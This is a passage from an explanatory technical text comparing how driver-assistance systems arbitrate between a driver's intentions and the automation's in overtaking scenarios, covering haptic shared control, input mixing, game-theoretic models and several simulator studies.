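If a driver behind a lorry wants to overtake but the Stanford system infers that they want to follow, it pushes the wheel back towards the lane centre and holds back the acceleration. The driver has to work against the system while the gaps in front and behind keep shrinking. The resistance may also grow, because the stiffness rises as the inferred manoeuvre becomes more dangerous, and following becomes more dangerous as the gap to the lorry shrinks. When the system recognises the driver's intention, the torque changes direction while the driver is still pushing, which could make the car swing out too far.

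The opposite error is to infer that the driver wants to overtake when they want to stay in their lane. A driver might move left within the lane to see past the lorry, or signal early to warn the traffic behind but intend to let the faster car go first. The system would then pull towards the left lane and might accelerate, which is dangerous if the sensors have missed a vehicle there.

A larger hysteresis penalty makes this second error less likely but the first more likely. The turn signal eases this trade-off only for drivers who use it. The head-up display can at least help drivers understand the resistance. If they are steering left and see the spheres stay behind the lorry, they know which manoeuvre the system has inferred.

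Drivers may not put up with many such errors. Labrujere, Petermeijer and colleagues (2020) note in *The Effect of Complementing Haptic Shared Control with Visual Feedback* that when the automation's plan differs from the driver's, its steering forces can annoy drivers so much that they stop using the system. They tested displays of the automation's planned path in a simulator where the automation started the overtaking manoeuvre, sometimes early and sometimes late. A driver can disagree with that timing even if the automation has correctly inferred that they want to overtake.

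## Rules that compare the driver's intention with the automation's

Once the car has inferred that the driver wants to overtake, it can compare that intention with the manoeuvre its planner has selected. If the two differ, the car needs a rule for which one to carry out. There are five possible cases, depending on whether the intentions agree and which of them are safe.

| Case | Driver wants to | Automation wants to | Situation on the road |
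|---|---|---|---|
| The intentions agree | Follow the lorry | Follow the lorry | The faster car is about to pass |
| They differ and both are safe | Overtake | Follow the lorry | The left lane is clear |
| Only the driver's is safe | Move left | Keep the lane | A ladder has fallen off the lorry and the sensors have missed it |
| Only the automation's is safe | Move left | Follow the lorry | The driver has overlooked the faster car |
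| Neither is safe | Move left | Keep the lane | The ladder is ahead and the faster car is alongside |

In this table, "safe" means actually safe, but the car can only estimate this from what its sensors have detected. Agreement between the driver and the car doesn't prove safety, because the driver and the sensors may both miss the ladder.

### Checking whether the driver's manoeuvre is safe

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose a simple rule in *A Human-Oriented Cooperative Driving Approach*. When the driver expresses an intention, for example with the turn signal, the automation assesses whether the manoeuvre is safe. If it is, the automation plans a trajectory for it. Otherwise, the automation plans a safe trajectory of its own. When overtaking and following are both safe, it plans whichever the driver prefers.

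The planner generates many candidate trajectories by combining different end positions across the road, durations and final speeds. It discards those that bend too sharply, accelerate too hard or hit an obstacle, and selects the remaining one with the lowest cost:

total cost = w₁ × comfort cost + w₂ × consistency cost + w₃ × efficiency cost

The comfort cost adds up the square of the jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes. The efficiency cost is the time the trajectory takes to reach its target. The consistency cost measures how far the trajectory departs from what the driver wants:

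consistency cost = ∫ (l(t) − l_target)² dt + ∫ (v(t) − v_target)² dt

Here l is the car's sideways position, l_target is the centre of the lane the driver wants, and v and v_target are the actual and desired speeds.

Suppose the driver wants to be in the left lane, 3.5 metres away, the car holds its speed and all three weights are 1. With lane changes that follow HAVEit's polynomial, the costs over five seconds are:

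| Trajectory | Comfort | Consistency | Efficiency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the right lane | 0 | 61.3 | 5 | 66.3 |
| Move left in five seconds | 2.8 | 24.0 | 5 | 31.8 |
| Move left in three seconds | 36.3 | 14.4 | 3 | 53.7 |

The five-second lane change is the better option because the quicker one's extra jerk outweighs the benefit of getting the driver into the left lane sooner. If the driver wants to stay in the right lane instead, staying has a penalty of only 5.

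As with HAVEit's weighted score, the safety check has to come before this calculation. If a vehicle were blocking the left lane and the planner kept that lane as its target, the best-rated remaining trajectory might leave the car straddling the lane marking. Giving the planner a new target avoids this.

The published collision test treats the car and the obstacle as circles that must not overlap, with the obstacle at a fixed position. This test alone would not rule out pulling out in front of the faster car, which is still 50 metres behind when the driver signals. The automation would also have to predict where that car will be several seconds later.

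### How much each side steers

Selecting a trajectory does not give the automation full control of the steering. The car blends the driver's steering angle with the automation's. Wang and colleagues use λ for the automation's share, so in terms of the driver's share the formula becomes:

steering angle = λ × driver's angle + (1 − λ) × automation's angle

A neural network sets the shares in every control cycle. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, with penalties for straying from the planned trajectory, for uncomfortable steering, for collisions and for conflict with the driver. The conflict penalty is

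|steering angle − driver's angle| + |driver state − (1 − λ)|

The first part favours a larger share for the driver, because the car then follows the driver's steering more closely. The second part ties the automation's share to a number that represents the driver's state, so a distracted driver has less influence.

During training, a computer model took the driver's place, with a reaction delay of 0.2 seconds when concentrated, 0.3 when normal and 0.5 when distracted. The driver's share settled at about 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 in these three states, largely because training penalized the network when the share didn't match the state.

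The network receives the two steering angles, the driver's state and the car's sideways acceleration, offset and heading error. The positions of other vehicles and the result of the safety check affect the shares only indirectly, through the automation's steering and the car's distance from the planned path.

### Tests with human drivers

Wang and colleagues then illustrated the method with five scenarios in which people steered a simulator. In one, a driver travelling at 60 km/h behind a vehicle doing 40 km/h signalled left to overtake. The automation classified the manoeuvre as safe, reduced its share of control and planned the lane change.

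In another scenario, the driver signalled left but had overlooked a hazard in that lane. The automation yielded at first, but when it detected the hazard, it sharply increased its share of control and avoided it by passing the slower vehicle on the right, which the driver had not asked for. In a third scenario, the driver began to move right although a vehicle was approaching in that lane at 100 km/h. The automation again yielded at first, then held the car straight.

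The brief yielding to unsafe intentions may come from the network rather than the safety check. The network also reduced the automation's share of control when drivers began to steer into a bend, and raised it again later in the bend.

In a separate comparison, seven people aged 22 to 27 controlled only the steering while pressing buttons that lit up at random. They drove manually and with three methods of sharing the steering, without knowing which was which. One method used a fixed share for each driver state, one calculated the share from the driver's ability and involvement, and the third was the new method.

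| Average result | Manual | Fixed share | Calculated share | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation from the path | 22.5 | 11.4 | 11.1 | 9.8 |
| Driver's steering effort | 9.4 | 19.8 | 16.3 | 6.1 |
| Conflict with the automation | – | 7.8 | 6.3 | 2.4 |
| Satisfaction, from 0 to 4 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.6 |

The older methods kept the car closer to the path than manual driving did, but drivers had to steer much more. With the new method, they steered less than when driving manually and reacted faster to the buttons.

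These results favour the new method, but two of the measures need careful interpretation. The study measures conflict as the difference between the driver's steering and the car's, which the method was trained to reduce. It measures safety by deviation from the path, so a driver who leaves the path to avoid a ladder would score as less safe. The group was also small and young, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the method thoroughly on real roads.

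### Treating disagreement as a reason to yield

Another rule gives the driver more control without a check on whether the driver's manoeuvre is safe. Li, Li and colleagues (2017) designed it for cars whose steering wheel has no mechanical link to the road wheels, and describe it in *Indirect Shared Control of Highly Automated Vehicles for Cooperative Driving*. The driver's share of control is normally 0.3, but it jumps to 0.7 if the driver seems to be following a different path from the automation. The rule is intended for cases where the automation has not detected an obstacle.

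To detect the disagreement, the automation calculates how the driver would steer if both were following the same path. It compares this with the driver's actual steering over a sliding window, which always covers the most recent second:

disagreement = |sum of (actual angle − expected angle) over the last 50 samples| ÷ 50

The driver's share changes when the result reaches 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees of steering-wheel angle. Deviations to the left and right cancel out, so a driver who only wavers does not trigger the change. A constant deviation of 0.2 radians triggers it after half a second, one of 0.1 radians triggers it after a full second, and one of 0.05 radians never triggers it.

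In the simulation, the automation took one second to detect that the driver wanted to avoid the obstacle. A car at 110 km/h travels 31 metres in that time. A lower detection threshold would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms, and the right threshold depends on the driver. Li and colleagues also considered a button for requesting more control, but the driver might not have time to press it.

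They found that when the driver and the automation followed the same path, giving the automation a larger share of control reduced the driver's effort and made steering more accurate. When the driver had to avoid an obstacle, a larger share increased the driver's effort and made the manoeuvre less successful, because the automation kept pulling the car back to the original path.

Suppose the automation wants to go straight and the driver needs a combined angle of 10 degrees to get round the ladder. The driver has to turn the wheel 33 degrees if the driver's share is 0.3, but only 14 degrees if it is 0.7. If the share rises from 0.3 to 0.7 while the driver is holding the wheel at 33 degrees, the combined angle suddenly rises to 23 degrees, and the driver has to ease off at once to avoid swerving too far.

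Li and colleagues noticed a sudden drop in the driver's steering at this moment and recommended a smoother change. Their driver was a computer model that had already learned how the automation steers. A real driver using the system for the first time might react too strongly or too late.

### Requests and overrides in Vanholme's rules

In highly automated driving, Vanholme's planner checks the driver's requests but not direct movements of the controls. It can refuse a lane that the driver requests, but the driver can overpower the steering forces that keep the car in its lane. A decisive movement of the wheel or pedals gives the driver direct control of the steering or speed.

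In the modes with less automation, the steering forces help an inattentive driver and are strong enough to keep the car in its lane if the driver does not react. The driver can brake or accelerate directly in every mode, but the car also brakes by itself to avoid a collision. The rules do not specify what happens if the driver presses the accelerator while the car is braking for an obstacle.

If another road user breaks the rules and a crash is unavoidable, Vanholme's car brakes as hard as it can. It does not make an illegal lane change to escape, partly to keep liability simpler. A human driver in the same situation might swerve, which could avoid the crash or cause another.

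### Choosing the mode instead of the manoeuvre

HAVEit's Mode Selection and Arbitration Unit determines how much of the driving the automation does, but not whether to overtake. Flemisch and colleagues describe its inputs as the driver's actions, the driver's state and information about the vehicle and its surroundings. A camera tracks the driver's eyes, and software checks the steering for signs of drowsiness or distraction. The unit uses these inputs to identify the available modes and the best one among them, and triggers a change if the car is not in that mode.

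If an alert driver wants to overtake but the co-pilot would follow the vehicle ahead, this unit does not resolve the conflict. It can affect the outcome only indirectly, through the mode, which determines how strongly the automation acts on the controls.

Baltzer and colleagues extended the unit for H-Mode and made it part of an "interaction mediator". The mediator's second unit selects the manoeuvre, the third adjusts the trajectory, and the fourth, the coupling valve, combines the driver's commands with the automation's. The automation might supply 30% of the steering angle in Tight Rein, while it supplies most of the control in Loose Rein.

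The mediator has two procedures for emergencies. One gives a large part of the control back to a driver who steers, brakes or accelerates hard enough. The other gradually takes control away from the driver if the car is heading for an obstacle and the driver does nothing to improve the situation. The driver first feels double ticks, then vibrations and a growing counterforce, until the automation brakes or evades the obstacle by itself. The driver can regain control by steering towards the automation's preferred path.

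A hard swerve around the undetected ladder should therefore give the driver control. But if the sensors mistake a cloud of spray for an obstacle, a driver who knows the road is clear and keeps going might lose control to the automation. Baltzer and colleagues write that the procedure for taking control away from the driver as the car approaches another vehicle needs further experiments.

### Joint decisions and negotiation

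The mediator can also combine the driver's and the automation's preferences for each manoeuvre. Altendorf, Weßel and colleagues describe one way to do this in *Joint Decision Making and Cooperative Driver-Vehicle Interaction during Critical Driving Situations*. The automation gives each manoeuvre a numerical preference, and the driver expresses a preference through the direction and strength of movements at the controls. The mediator then selects the manoeuvre with the most combined support.

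In an invented example, the automation rates following at 0.7 and overtaking at 0.5. The driver pushes the wheel to the left, which the mediator counts as 0.1 for following and 0.6 for overtaking. Adding the ratings gives 0.8 for following and 1.1 for overtaking, so the mediator chooses overtaking. The car overtakes only if the automation has also assessed that option and found no reason to block it. Without this condition, a driver who pushed hard enough could make the car overtake no matter how dangerous it was.

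The mediator adds up support for whole manoeuvres because averaging the commands could be disastrous. If the driver intends to turn left at a junction and the automation plans to turn right, the average is straight ahead, which matches neither plan. Altendorf and colleagues insist that the mediator choose left or right.

Altendorf and colleagues prefer to prevent such conflicts by exchanging information early. If a display of the available trajectories omits overtaking, the driver may look again and find a car in the blind spot. The automation can also warn of a traffic jam that the driver cannot yet see. When there is no time for this, the mediator has to decide. It might brake if the driver cannot react quickly enough, but it must also let the driver intervene if cruise control fails to react to a stopped car. They implemented the model in a simulator but were still running experiments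 to validate it.

Simon Rothfuß and Sören Hohmann in Karlsruhe have worked on models of negotiation, another way to reach a joint decision. In general, each side starts with its preferred option and may give way if the other insists. In a simple invented example, the automation scores following 0.2 higher than overtaking and lowers this difference by 0.1 for every second the driver keeps pushing left. After two seconds it agrees to overtake.

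This lets a driver with a strong preference prevail and one with a weak preference give way. It also takes time, and in those two seconds the car gets 11 metres closer to the lorry and the faster car gets 11 metres closer from behind. Negotiation therefore suits disagreements in which both manoeuvres are safe and likely to stay safe.

### What the rules do in each case

The table applies four of the rules to the five cases. HAVEit's mode selection unit is missing because it does not choose between manoeuvres.

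| Case | Wang and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Vanholme, highly automated mode | Altendorf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The intentions agree | Plan the shared manoeuvre | Driver's share stays at 0.3 | Carry out the shared manoeuvre | Carry out the shared manoeuvre |
| They differ and both are safe | Plan the driver's manoeuvre | Driver's share rises to 0.7 | Use the lane the driver requests | Carry out the driver's manoeuvre unless the car blocks it |
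| Only the driver's is safe | Plan the driver's manoeuvre if the car recognises that it is safe | Driver's share rises to 0.7 | Check the request, but let the driver overpower the steering | Carry out the driver's manoeuvre unless the car blocks it |
| Only the automation's is safe | Plan the automation's manoeuvre if the car recognises the danger | Driver's share still rises to 0.7 | Reject the request if the car recognises the danger, but let the driver overpower the steering | Block the driver's manoeuvre if the car recognises the danger |
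| Neither is safe | Look for another safe trajectory | Driver's share rises to 0.7 | Brake as hard as possible if no safe trajectory exists | Brake, or change lanes if the next lane is free |

The entries for Vanholme and for Altendorf and colleagues depend on the driver expressing a preference clearly enough for the car to recognise it. In the last row, the car can look for another trajectory or brake only if it has detected that its own plan is unsafe. If it has not detected the ladder, it will respond as if only the driver were wrong.

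### When the driver has seen something the car has not

The safety check in Wang and colleagues' rule relies on the automation's own perception, so it may give the wrong result when the driver has noticed a hazard that the sensors have missed. The rule still works in some of these situations. Suppose the driver sees the ladder and signals left, and the sensors correctly show that the left lane is clear. The lane change passes the safety check, and the automation plans it without needing the driver's reason.

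The rule fails if the sensors also wrongly report a vehicle in the left lane. The automation then rejects the driver's manoeuvre and plans to stay in the lane with the ladder. The rule can also fail if the only way out is onto the hard shoulder and the car treats this as forbidden.

If a driver swerves without time to signal, the automation still aims for the lane centre. For the network that sets the shares, this is much like another of the five scenarios, in which a distracted driver drifted out of the lane and the automation sharply increased its share and steered back. The driver's state might distinguish the two situations, since the driver who swerves is attentive, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

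They did test a failure in which the automation became unreliable about 40 metres before an obstacle. The system immediately alerted the driver and raised the driver's share from 0.5 to 1. At 60 km/h, this left the driver 2.4 seconds before reaching the obstacle. The driver avoided it, although the car's path became slightly unstable.

However, the system in that test had information that the automation had failed. When a working sensor fails to detect a ladder, its data look the same as they would for an empty lane, so nothing prompts the system to hand over control. None of the five scenarios involved a hazard that only the driver had noticed.

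Li and colleagues' rule works better in this case because the disagreement itself gives the driver more control, but it still takes time. A driver who sees the ladder 60 metres ahead at 110 km/h will reach it in about two seconds, so a one-second delay uses up half the time available. Vanholme's rules let the driver overpower the steering without waiting for any assessment.

No rule helps if the driver notices the hazard too late. In HAVEit's simulator test, drivers reacted late to sudden events that the automation had missed, but they could take over quickly when they knew the system's limits and could predict them. Drivers can't predict a hazard such as a ladder on the road in this way.

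### When the driver is wrong

A driver who is falling asleep can deviate from the planned path just as steadily as one who is avoiding a ladder. The rule of Li and colleagues would raise the sleepy driver's share of control to 0.7 when the automation should have more control. Vanholme has the car stop safely when the driver is no longer monitoring the system, but this does not cover mistakes by an alert driver.

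Altendorf and colleagues give an example similar to the lorry scene. The car has begun to pull out when the vehicle ahead brakes sharply, while another approaches from behind in the next lane. The automation can monitor both vehicles at once, which the driver cannot do. If the driver continues the lane change without having seen the vehicle behind, a car that always followed the driver's input would cause a collision it could have prevented.

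This is the best argument for letting the automation block a manoeuvre. Those who want the driver to prevail can reply that the automation's wide view is useful only if it recognises what is there. Vanholme accepts that some human drivers will avoid accidents that some driving systems cannot, and vice versa. Which should prevail therefore depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, as well as on how often the driver and the automation are right.

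Suppose, for illustration, that the driver is right in nine out of ten disagreements about overtaking. Blocking a safe lane change causes a short delay, with a harm of 1, and allowing a dangerous one causes a crash, with a harm of 1,000. The average harm is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 from blocking and 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 from yielding. The automation should therefore block the lane change if it detects a danger, even though the driver is usually right.

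A ladder in the lane reverses the comparison. Blocking a driver who is right causes a crash, so the average harm from blocking is 0.9 × 1,000 = 900. If the left lane is clear, yielding to a driver who is wrong about the ladder causes only an unnecessary lane change, so the average harm from yielding is 0.1. The automation should yield, but if it has not detected the ladder, it will use the first calculation.

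The way the driver steers could help the automation decide whether to block the manoeuvre. People who only want to pass a lorry seldom wrench the wheel to the left, so a sharp movement by an attentive driver is evidence of a hazard that the sensors may have missed. A rule could then require much stronger evidence of danger in the left lane before blocking the driver. The driver could still be wrong, since people also swerve in panic into lanes they have not checked.

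## How override works at the wheel and pedals

A driver who turns the steering wheel to avoid a ladder will miss it only if the road wheels turn too. In most cars, a steel column connects the steering wheel to the road wheels, so the driver and the automation's motor turn the same shaft. In a steer-by-wire car such as Stanford's X1, software sets the angle of the road wheels.

According to the 2020 review by Marcano and colleagues, the driver has final control in a car with a steering column if they apply enough force. In a steer-by-wire car, the automation has final control because software processes the driver's command before the car carries it out. Engineers decide how much force the driver needs and what the software does with the command.

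### Two torques on one steering wheel

In haptic shared control, the driver and the motor both apply torque to the steering wheel, and the driver feels the motor's pull. Each acts roughly like a spring that pulls the wheel towards a preferred angle. Ignoring the forces from the road, the wheel settles at

wheel angle = (K_d × driver's angle + K_a × automation's angle) ÷ (K_d + K_a)

where K_d is the stiffness of the driver's arms and K_a is the stiffness of the automation's control. In an invented example, the driver aims for 6 degrees to the left to get round an obstacle, the automation's target is 2 degrees to the right, and K_a is 0.2 newton metres per degree.

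| Driver's arms | K_d | Driver's torque | Wheel angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | 0.05 | 0.3 Nm | 0.4° right |
| Normal | 0.2 | 0.8 Nm | 2° left |
| Stiff | 0.6 | 1.2 Nm | 4° left |

*Who's the Boss?* (Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2020) describes drivers overriding the automation in haptic shared control by stiffening their arms, which they do by gripping harder and tensing opposing muscles at the same time. When they relax, the motor steers again. The fraction K_d ÷ (K_d + K_a) works like the driver's share λ, and the driver sets it from moment to moment without pressing a button.

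A driver can overpower the steering motor only if the motor is weak enough or something limits its torque. The motor in Bhardwaj and colleagues' simulator could produce up to 66 newton metres. On its 38-centimetre steering wheel, that is a force of about 350 newtons at the rim, or the weight of 35 kilograms. The researchers programmed the motor to apply much less torque so that participants could easily override it.

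Marcano and colleagues explain that stiffness is one of four things engineers can set separately. The second is the path the motor follows. People tend to cut bends, so a motor that keeps to the lane centre will resist them even when they are driving well. The third is a supporting torque, which turns the wheel into a bend even if the car is exactly on its path. The fourth is a correcting torque, which grows as the car strays from the path. Lowering the stiffness makes the automation easier to override without removing the guidance it gives a driver who agrees with it.

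### Stiff arms or a button

Bhardwaj and colleagues compared haptic shared control with two other ways of transferring control. Eleven people drove a simulated vehicle at a constant 10 metres per second along a road with ten obstacles on the centreline. On each run, two obstacles were invisible to the driver and two others were invisible to the automation. The participants knew this, but didn't know which obstacles would be invisible.

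With the "autopilot", the automation steered until the driver pressed a button on the wheel. With "active safety", the driver steered until the automation predicted a collision and took over with stiffer control. The table shows how many obstacles drivers hit.

| | Both could detect it | Only the automation could | Only the driver could | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active safety | 3 of 198 | 19 of 66 | 0 of 66 | 22 of 330 |
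| Haptic shared control | 1 of 198 | 3 of 66 | 2 of 66 | 6 of 330 |
| Autopilot with button | 5 of 198 | 4 of 66 | 1 of 66 | 10 of 330 |

When only the driver could see the obstacle, stiffening the arms worked about as well as pressing the button, and active safety had no hits because the driver was already steering. Active safety did much worse when only the automation could detect the obstacle. This was the only significant difference in hits between the methods.

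Haptic shared control had a small advantage in timing. On average, the vehicle began to leave the centreline 11.3 metres before the obstacle, compared with 10.4 metres with the autopilot. For obstacles the automation missed, the averages were 9.7 and 8.3 metres, a difference of 0.14 seconds at 10 metres per second.

The participants expected the automation to miss a fifth of the obstacles, and they had about four seconds to react to each one they could see. A driver on a motorway would be moving three times as fast and might not have had to override the automation for months.

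### When the car averages two commands

In a steer-by-wire car, software can blend the two steering commands according to the driver's share λ, as in the rules of Wang, Pang and colleagues and of Li and colleagues. Engineers call this input mixing. Suppose the driver steers 6 degrees left to pass an obstacle on the left, and the automation steers 2 degrees right to pass it on the right. If λ is 0.3, the car's steering angle is

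0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × (−2) = 1.8 − 1.4 = 0.4 degrees left

and the car drives almost straight at the obstacle. Over a short distance, a car's sideways movement is roughly proportional to its steering angle. If 6 degrees would move the car 3 metres to the left before it reached the obstacle, 0.4 degrees would move it 20 centimetres. Either plan might have worked alone, but their average causes a crash. Altendorf and colleagues avoid this by choosing one whole manoeuvre before the car blends any commands.

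The driver can compensate by turning the wheel further, but this becomes impractical when λ is small. If λ is 0.1, the driver would have to turn the wheel (6 + 0.9 × 2) ÷ 0.1 = 78 degrees to get 6 degrees of steering from the car. If λ is 0, turning the wheel has no effect.

The driver may also not notice the problem in time. With a steering column, the driver can feel the motor overpowering them. In a steer-by-wire car, a separate motor produces the feel of the wheel, so the wheel can turn easily while the car barely responds. This makes mixing more comfortable than haptic shared control, but Marcano and colleagues stress that the driver must still be able to feel through the wheel what the automation is about to do.

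Averaging is no safer at the pedals. If the driver brakes at 6 metres per second squared while the automation holds its speed, a λ of 0.3 means the car brakes at only 1.8. From 110 km/h, it would then need 259 metres to stop instead of 78. The car could instead follow whichever command brakes harder, so the automation could never weaken the driver's braking. But if the automation braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, the driver could cancel the braking only if the accelerator overrode it.

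### Letting the driver's share vary

No fixed λ suits every situation, so many designs change it while the car is moving. Wang and colleagues describe several methods in their 2020 review. In Jiang and Astolfi's method, the software classifies the situation, including the driver's input, as safe, close to danger or dangerous. The car responds only to the driver when the situation is safe (λ = 1) and only to the automation when it is dangerous (λ = 0). When it is close to danger, the car blends the two inputs according to a preset rule.

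Other designs use an exponential function to change the share smoothly. The formula that Wang and colleagues print has a minus sign in the denominator, so it never produces a share between 0 and 1. With a plus sign, it gives an S-shaped curve. One possible version, with invented settings, depends on the time T in seconds until a collision:

λ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2(T − 2)))

The table applies it to the driver who steers 6 degrees left while the automation steers 2 degrees right.

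| Time to collision | Driver's share | Car's steering angle |
|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 0.98 | 5.9° left |
| 3 s | 0.88 | 5.0° left |
| 2 s | 0.50 | 2.0° left |
| 1 s | 0.12 | 1.0° right |

The driver's share of the steering changes smoothly, but the steering still points straight ahead for a moment, about 1.5 seconds before the collision. If the driver is already getting past the obstacle on the left, the time to collision stops falling and the driver keeps control. If the driver starts late, the car takes away their share in the middle of the swerve.

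A third approach uses how busy the driver is to estimate how much help they need. The estimated need follows a U-shaped curve, because drivers who are doing very little may be inattentive and those doing a great deal may be overloaded. In one design Wang and colleagues cite, the software measures the driver's activity by the steering angle, then multiplies the resulting need for help by the torque the car requires. If the driver swerved round a ladder that the sensors had missed, the software could mistake the large steering angle for overload and apply more torque in the wrong direction.

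### Steering as a game

Some researchers model the driver and the automation as players in a game, in which each one's best action depends on what the other does. Each player tries to minimise a quantity, such as the car's distance from a desired path plus the player's own effort. Wang and colleagues distinguish three versions, which differ in the information they assume each player has.

In a Nash equilibrium, the players act at the same time, and neither can do better by changing only their own action. To predict what the automation will do, the driver needs some knowledge of its target and how it weighs effort. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player leads and the other follows. A driver who follows needs to know what the automation is doing, while a driver who leads needs to know how it will respond. In a Pareto solution, the players cooperate using information about each other's desired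 paths, so that neither can do better without making the other worse off.

An invented example shows how the results differ. The car's steering angle is the sum of the driver's and the automation's contributions. The driver's target is again 6 degrees left and the automation's is 2 degrees right. Each player's penalty is the square of the difference between the steering angle and that player's target, plus the square of the player's own contribution. The Pareto solution shown minimises the sum of the two penalties.

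| Version | Driver's contribution | Automation's contribution | Car's steering angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 4.7° left | 3.3° right | 1.3° left |
| Stackelberg, automation leads | 4.0° left | 2.0° right | 2.0° left |
| Stackelberg, driver leads | 2.8° left | 2.4° right | 0.4° left |
| Pareto | 0.8° left | 0.8° left | 1.6° left |

In the Nash equilibrium, most of the effort is wasted because the driver and the automation steer in opposite directions. Cooperation removes that conflict. A driver who leads saves effort, but the car ends up further from the driver's target. The name "leader" could therefore mislead someone trying to work out which design lets the driver prevail.

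None of the four solutions gets the car round the obstacle, because compromising between steering left and steering right lowers these costs. To avoid the obstacle, a game would need a much higher cost for a collision, or a prior decision about which side to pass on.

The assumptions about what each player knows are also hard to meet. A driver can feel the motor's torque but not the cost function that the automation is minimising, so the version in which the driver follows the automation seems the most realistic. Researchers also usually assume that both players are rational. Wang and colleagues warn that cooperation can fail if the automation misjudges the traffic or the driver's intention.

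### When the automation overrides the driver

Schwarting, Alonso-Mora and colleagues, in *Parallel Autonomy in Automated Vehicles*, avoid averaging altogether. Their planner looks for the safe trajectory that stays closest to what the driver is doing. It minimises

weight × [(steering angle − driver's)² + (acceleration − driver's)²] + trajectory cost

with separate weights for steering and acceleration. The trajectory cost favours smooth driving, progress along the road and staying near the lane centre. The planner considers only trajectories that stay on the road and keep the estimated probability of a collision below a set limit. Around every other vehicle it draws an ellipse that the car must not enter, and the ellipse grows with time because predictions become less certain.

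The planner looks about nine seconds ahead and recalculates ten times a second. The driver's next action is unknown, so the weight on the driver's current input falls to a tenth after half a second. Beyond that, the planner mostly assumes that the car will follow the lane.

If the driver steers 6 degrees left and the way is clear, the car steers almost exactly 6 degrees left. If a vehicle is in the way, the planner makes the smallest change that keeps the car safe, such as braking or steering less. The car does not follow an average of two plans.

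In most designs in this area, the automation drives and the driver can overrule it. *Safe Nonlinear Trajectory Generation for Parallel Autonomy with a Dynamic Vehicle Model* (Schwarting, Alonso-Mora and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that lets the person drive but overrules them when it predicts danger, and compares it to a guardian angel in the background. The driver cannot override the system by steering or accelerating harder, because the planner treats its limits on collisions as fixed and does not weigh them against the driver's wishes.

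The researchers tested the planner in a simulator with a real steering wheel and pedals. In 50 randomly generated scenarios at a junction, they deliberately gave it inputs that would have led to crashes, and there were no collisions. When an aggressive driver accelerated towards crossing traffic, the planner stopped the car and let it merge once there was a gap. It later braked when the driver accelerated towards the vehicle ahead, then allowed the driver to overtake after the oncoming traffic had passed. With a calm driver, it changed very little, and it didn't make the car pull away when the driver waited at the junction longer than necessary.

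The simulation gave the planner the positions of the road edges and all the other vehicles. On a real road, if the sensors miss a ladder but correctly show that the left lane is clear, the driver can steer round the ladder with almost no resistance. This is better than averaging, in which the automation would keep steering towards the lane centre. But like the safety check of Wang, Pang and colleagues, the planner can block the driver's escape if the sensors detect a vehicle that isn't there or the hard shoulder is marked as off limits on the map.

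### Taking over after automated driving

Drivers often have to override automation just after doing something else. Van Dintel (2019), in *Highly Automated Driving*, tested whether haptic shared control helps at that moment. In a simulator in Delft, 30 people played a game on a tablet-like screen while the car drove itself at 100 km/h. A stationary vehicle then appeared in their lane, and a beep and a flashing icon signalled that they should take over. They had either five or seven seconds before reaching the vehicle.

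Each participant did this ten times with traded control and ten times with haptic shared control. With traded control, the automation switched off completely as soon as the driver took over. With haptic shared control, the motor kept helping with the steering and guided the car through the lane change.

Drivers took about two seconds to react when they had five seconds' warning, and about 2.6 seconds when they had seven. The type of control made no significant difference to reaction time, as expected, because it took effect only after the driver reacted. In five of the 600 takeovers, the driver reacted too late and hit the stationary vehicle, four times with traded control and once with haptic shared control.

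With haptic shared control, drivers steered off the collision course earlier and with less sideways acceleration. Their paths also varied less from one takeover to the next. Van Dintel interprets this as better control of the car, but a system that guides every lane change along the same path would make the paths more similar whether or not drivers controlled the car better.

However, drivers passed closer to the stationary vehicle. The assistance always planned a four-second lane change, but a driver who took two seconds to react to a five-second warning had only three seconds left. Drivers therefore tried to steer more sharply than the motor did, and their torque and the motor's opposed each other more when the warning was shorter. This made the assistance least suitable for urgent lane changes. Van Dintel recommends adapting the path to the urgency and to the driver's first movements.

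A data recording error weakens the comparison. In 45 of the 150 traded-control trials meant to give drivers seven seconds' warning, they got only five, so van Dintel had to group these with the shorter-warning trials. Participants rated the two systems as similarly useful and satisfying.

### Steering forces in critical manoeuvres

Haptic shared control can also help steer a driver out of danger. Marcano, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of critical maneuvers based on shared control*, tested this with eight drivers in a moving simulator. In one scenario, the driver tried to overtake a slow lorry on a two-way road while another vehicle was approaching. The system raised the motor's maximum torque to 8 newton metres to help bring the car back into its lane. If overtaking was safe, the system reduced the torque and let the driver pass.

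In the other scenario, a motorcycle suddenly entered the lane while the car was travelling at 105 km/h. Once the predicted distance fell below 50 metres, the motor's torque limit rose from 3 to 12 newton metres, and the motor steered the car towards the edge of the road.

| | Overtaking, no support | Overtaking, shared control | Motorcycle, no support | Motorcycle, shared control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
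| Events | 46 | 41 | 72 | 81 |
| Crashes | 0 | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| Near misses | 26 | 13 | 28 | 16 |
| Complete road departures | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Large deviations from the lane | 6 | 4 | 41 | 22 |

Near misses fell from 57% of events to 32% in the overtaking scenario, and from 39% to 20% in the motorcycle scenario. Both crashes with shared control involved the same driver. Participants found driving with the support significantly more useful than driving without it, but not significantly more satisfying. Some described the sudden force as unpleasant but desirable in an emergency.

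These numbers come from only eight people, who each met the same danger repeatedly, so the events are not independent and the drivers may have learned what was coming. The automation's response to the danger was also correct every time. The study shows that a strong motor can help a driver who is making a mistake, but it did not test what happens when the motor steers the wrong way and the driver has to hold the wheel against it.

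A torque of 12 newton metres produces a force of about 63 newtons at the rim of a 38-centimetre wheel, equal to the weight of 6.4 kilograms. Many drivers could resist this if they were prepared. But the settings allowed the torque to rise by up to 400 newton metres per second, so the motor could go from zero to maximum torque in 0.03 seconds, well before anyone could react. The researchers suggest that steer-by-wire could avoid the uncomfortable and sometimes unsafe conflict at the wheel. It would also let the automation override the driver, who would be unable to resist.

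### How hard the driver has to push

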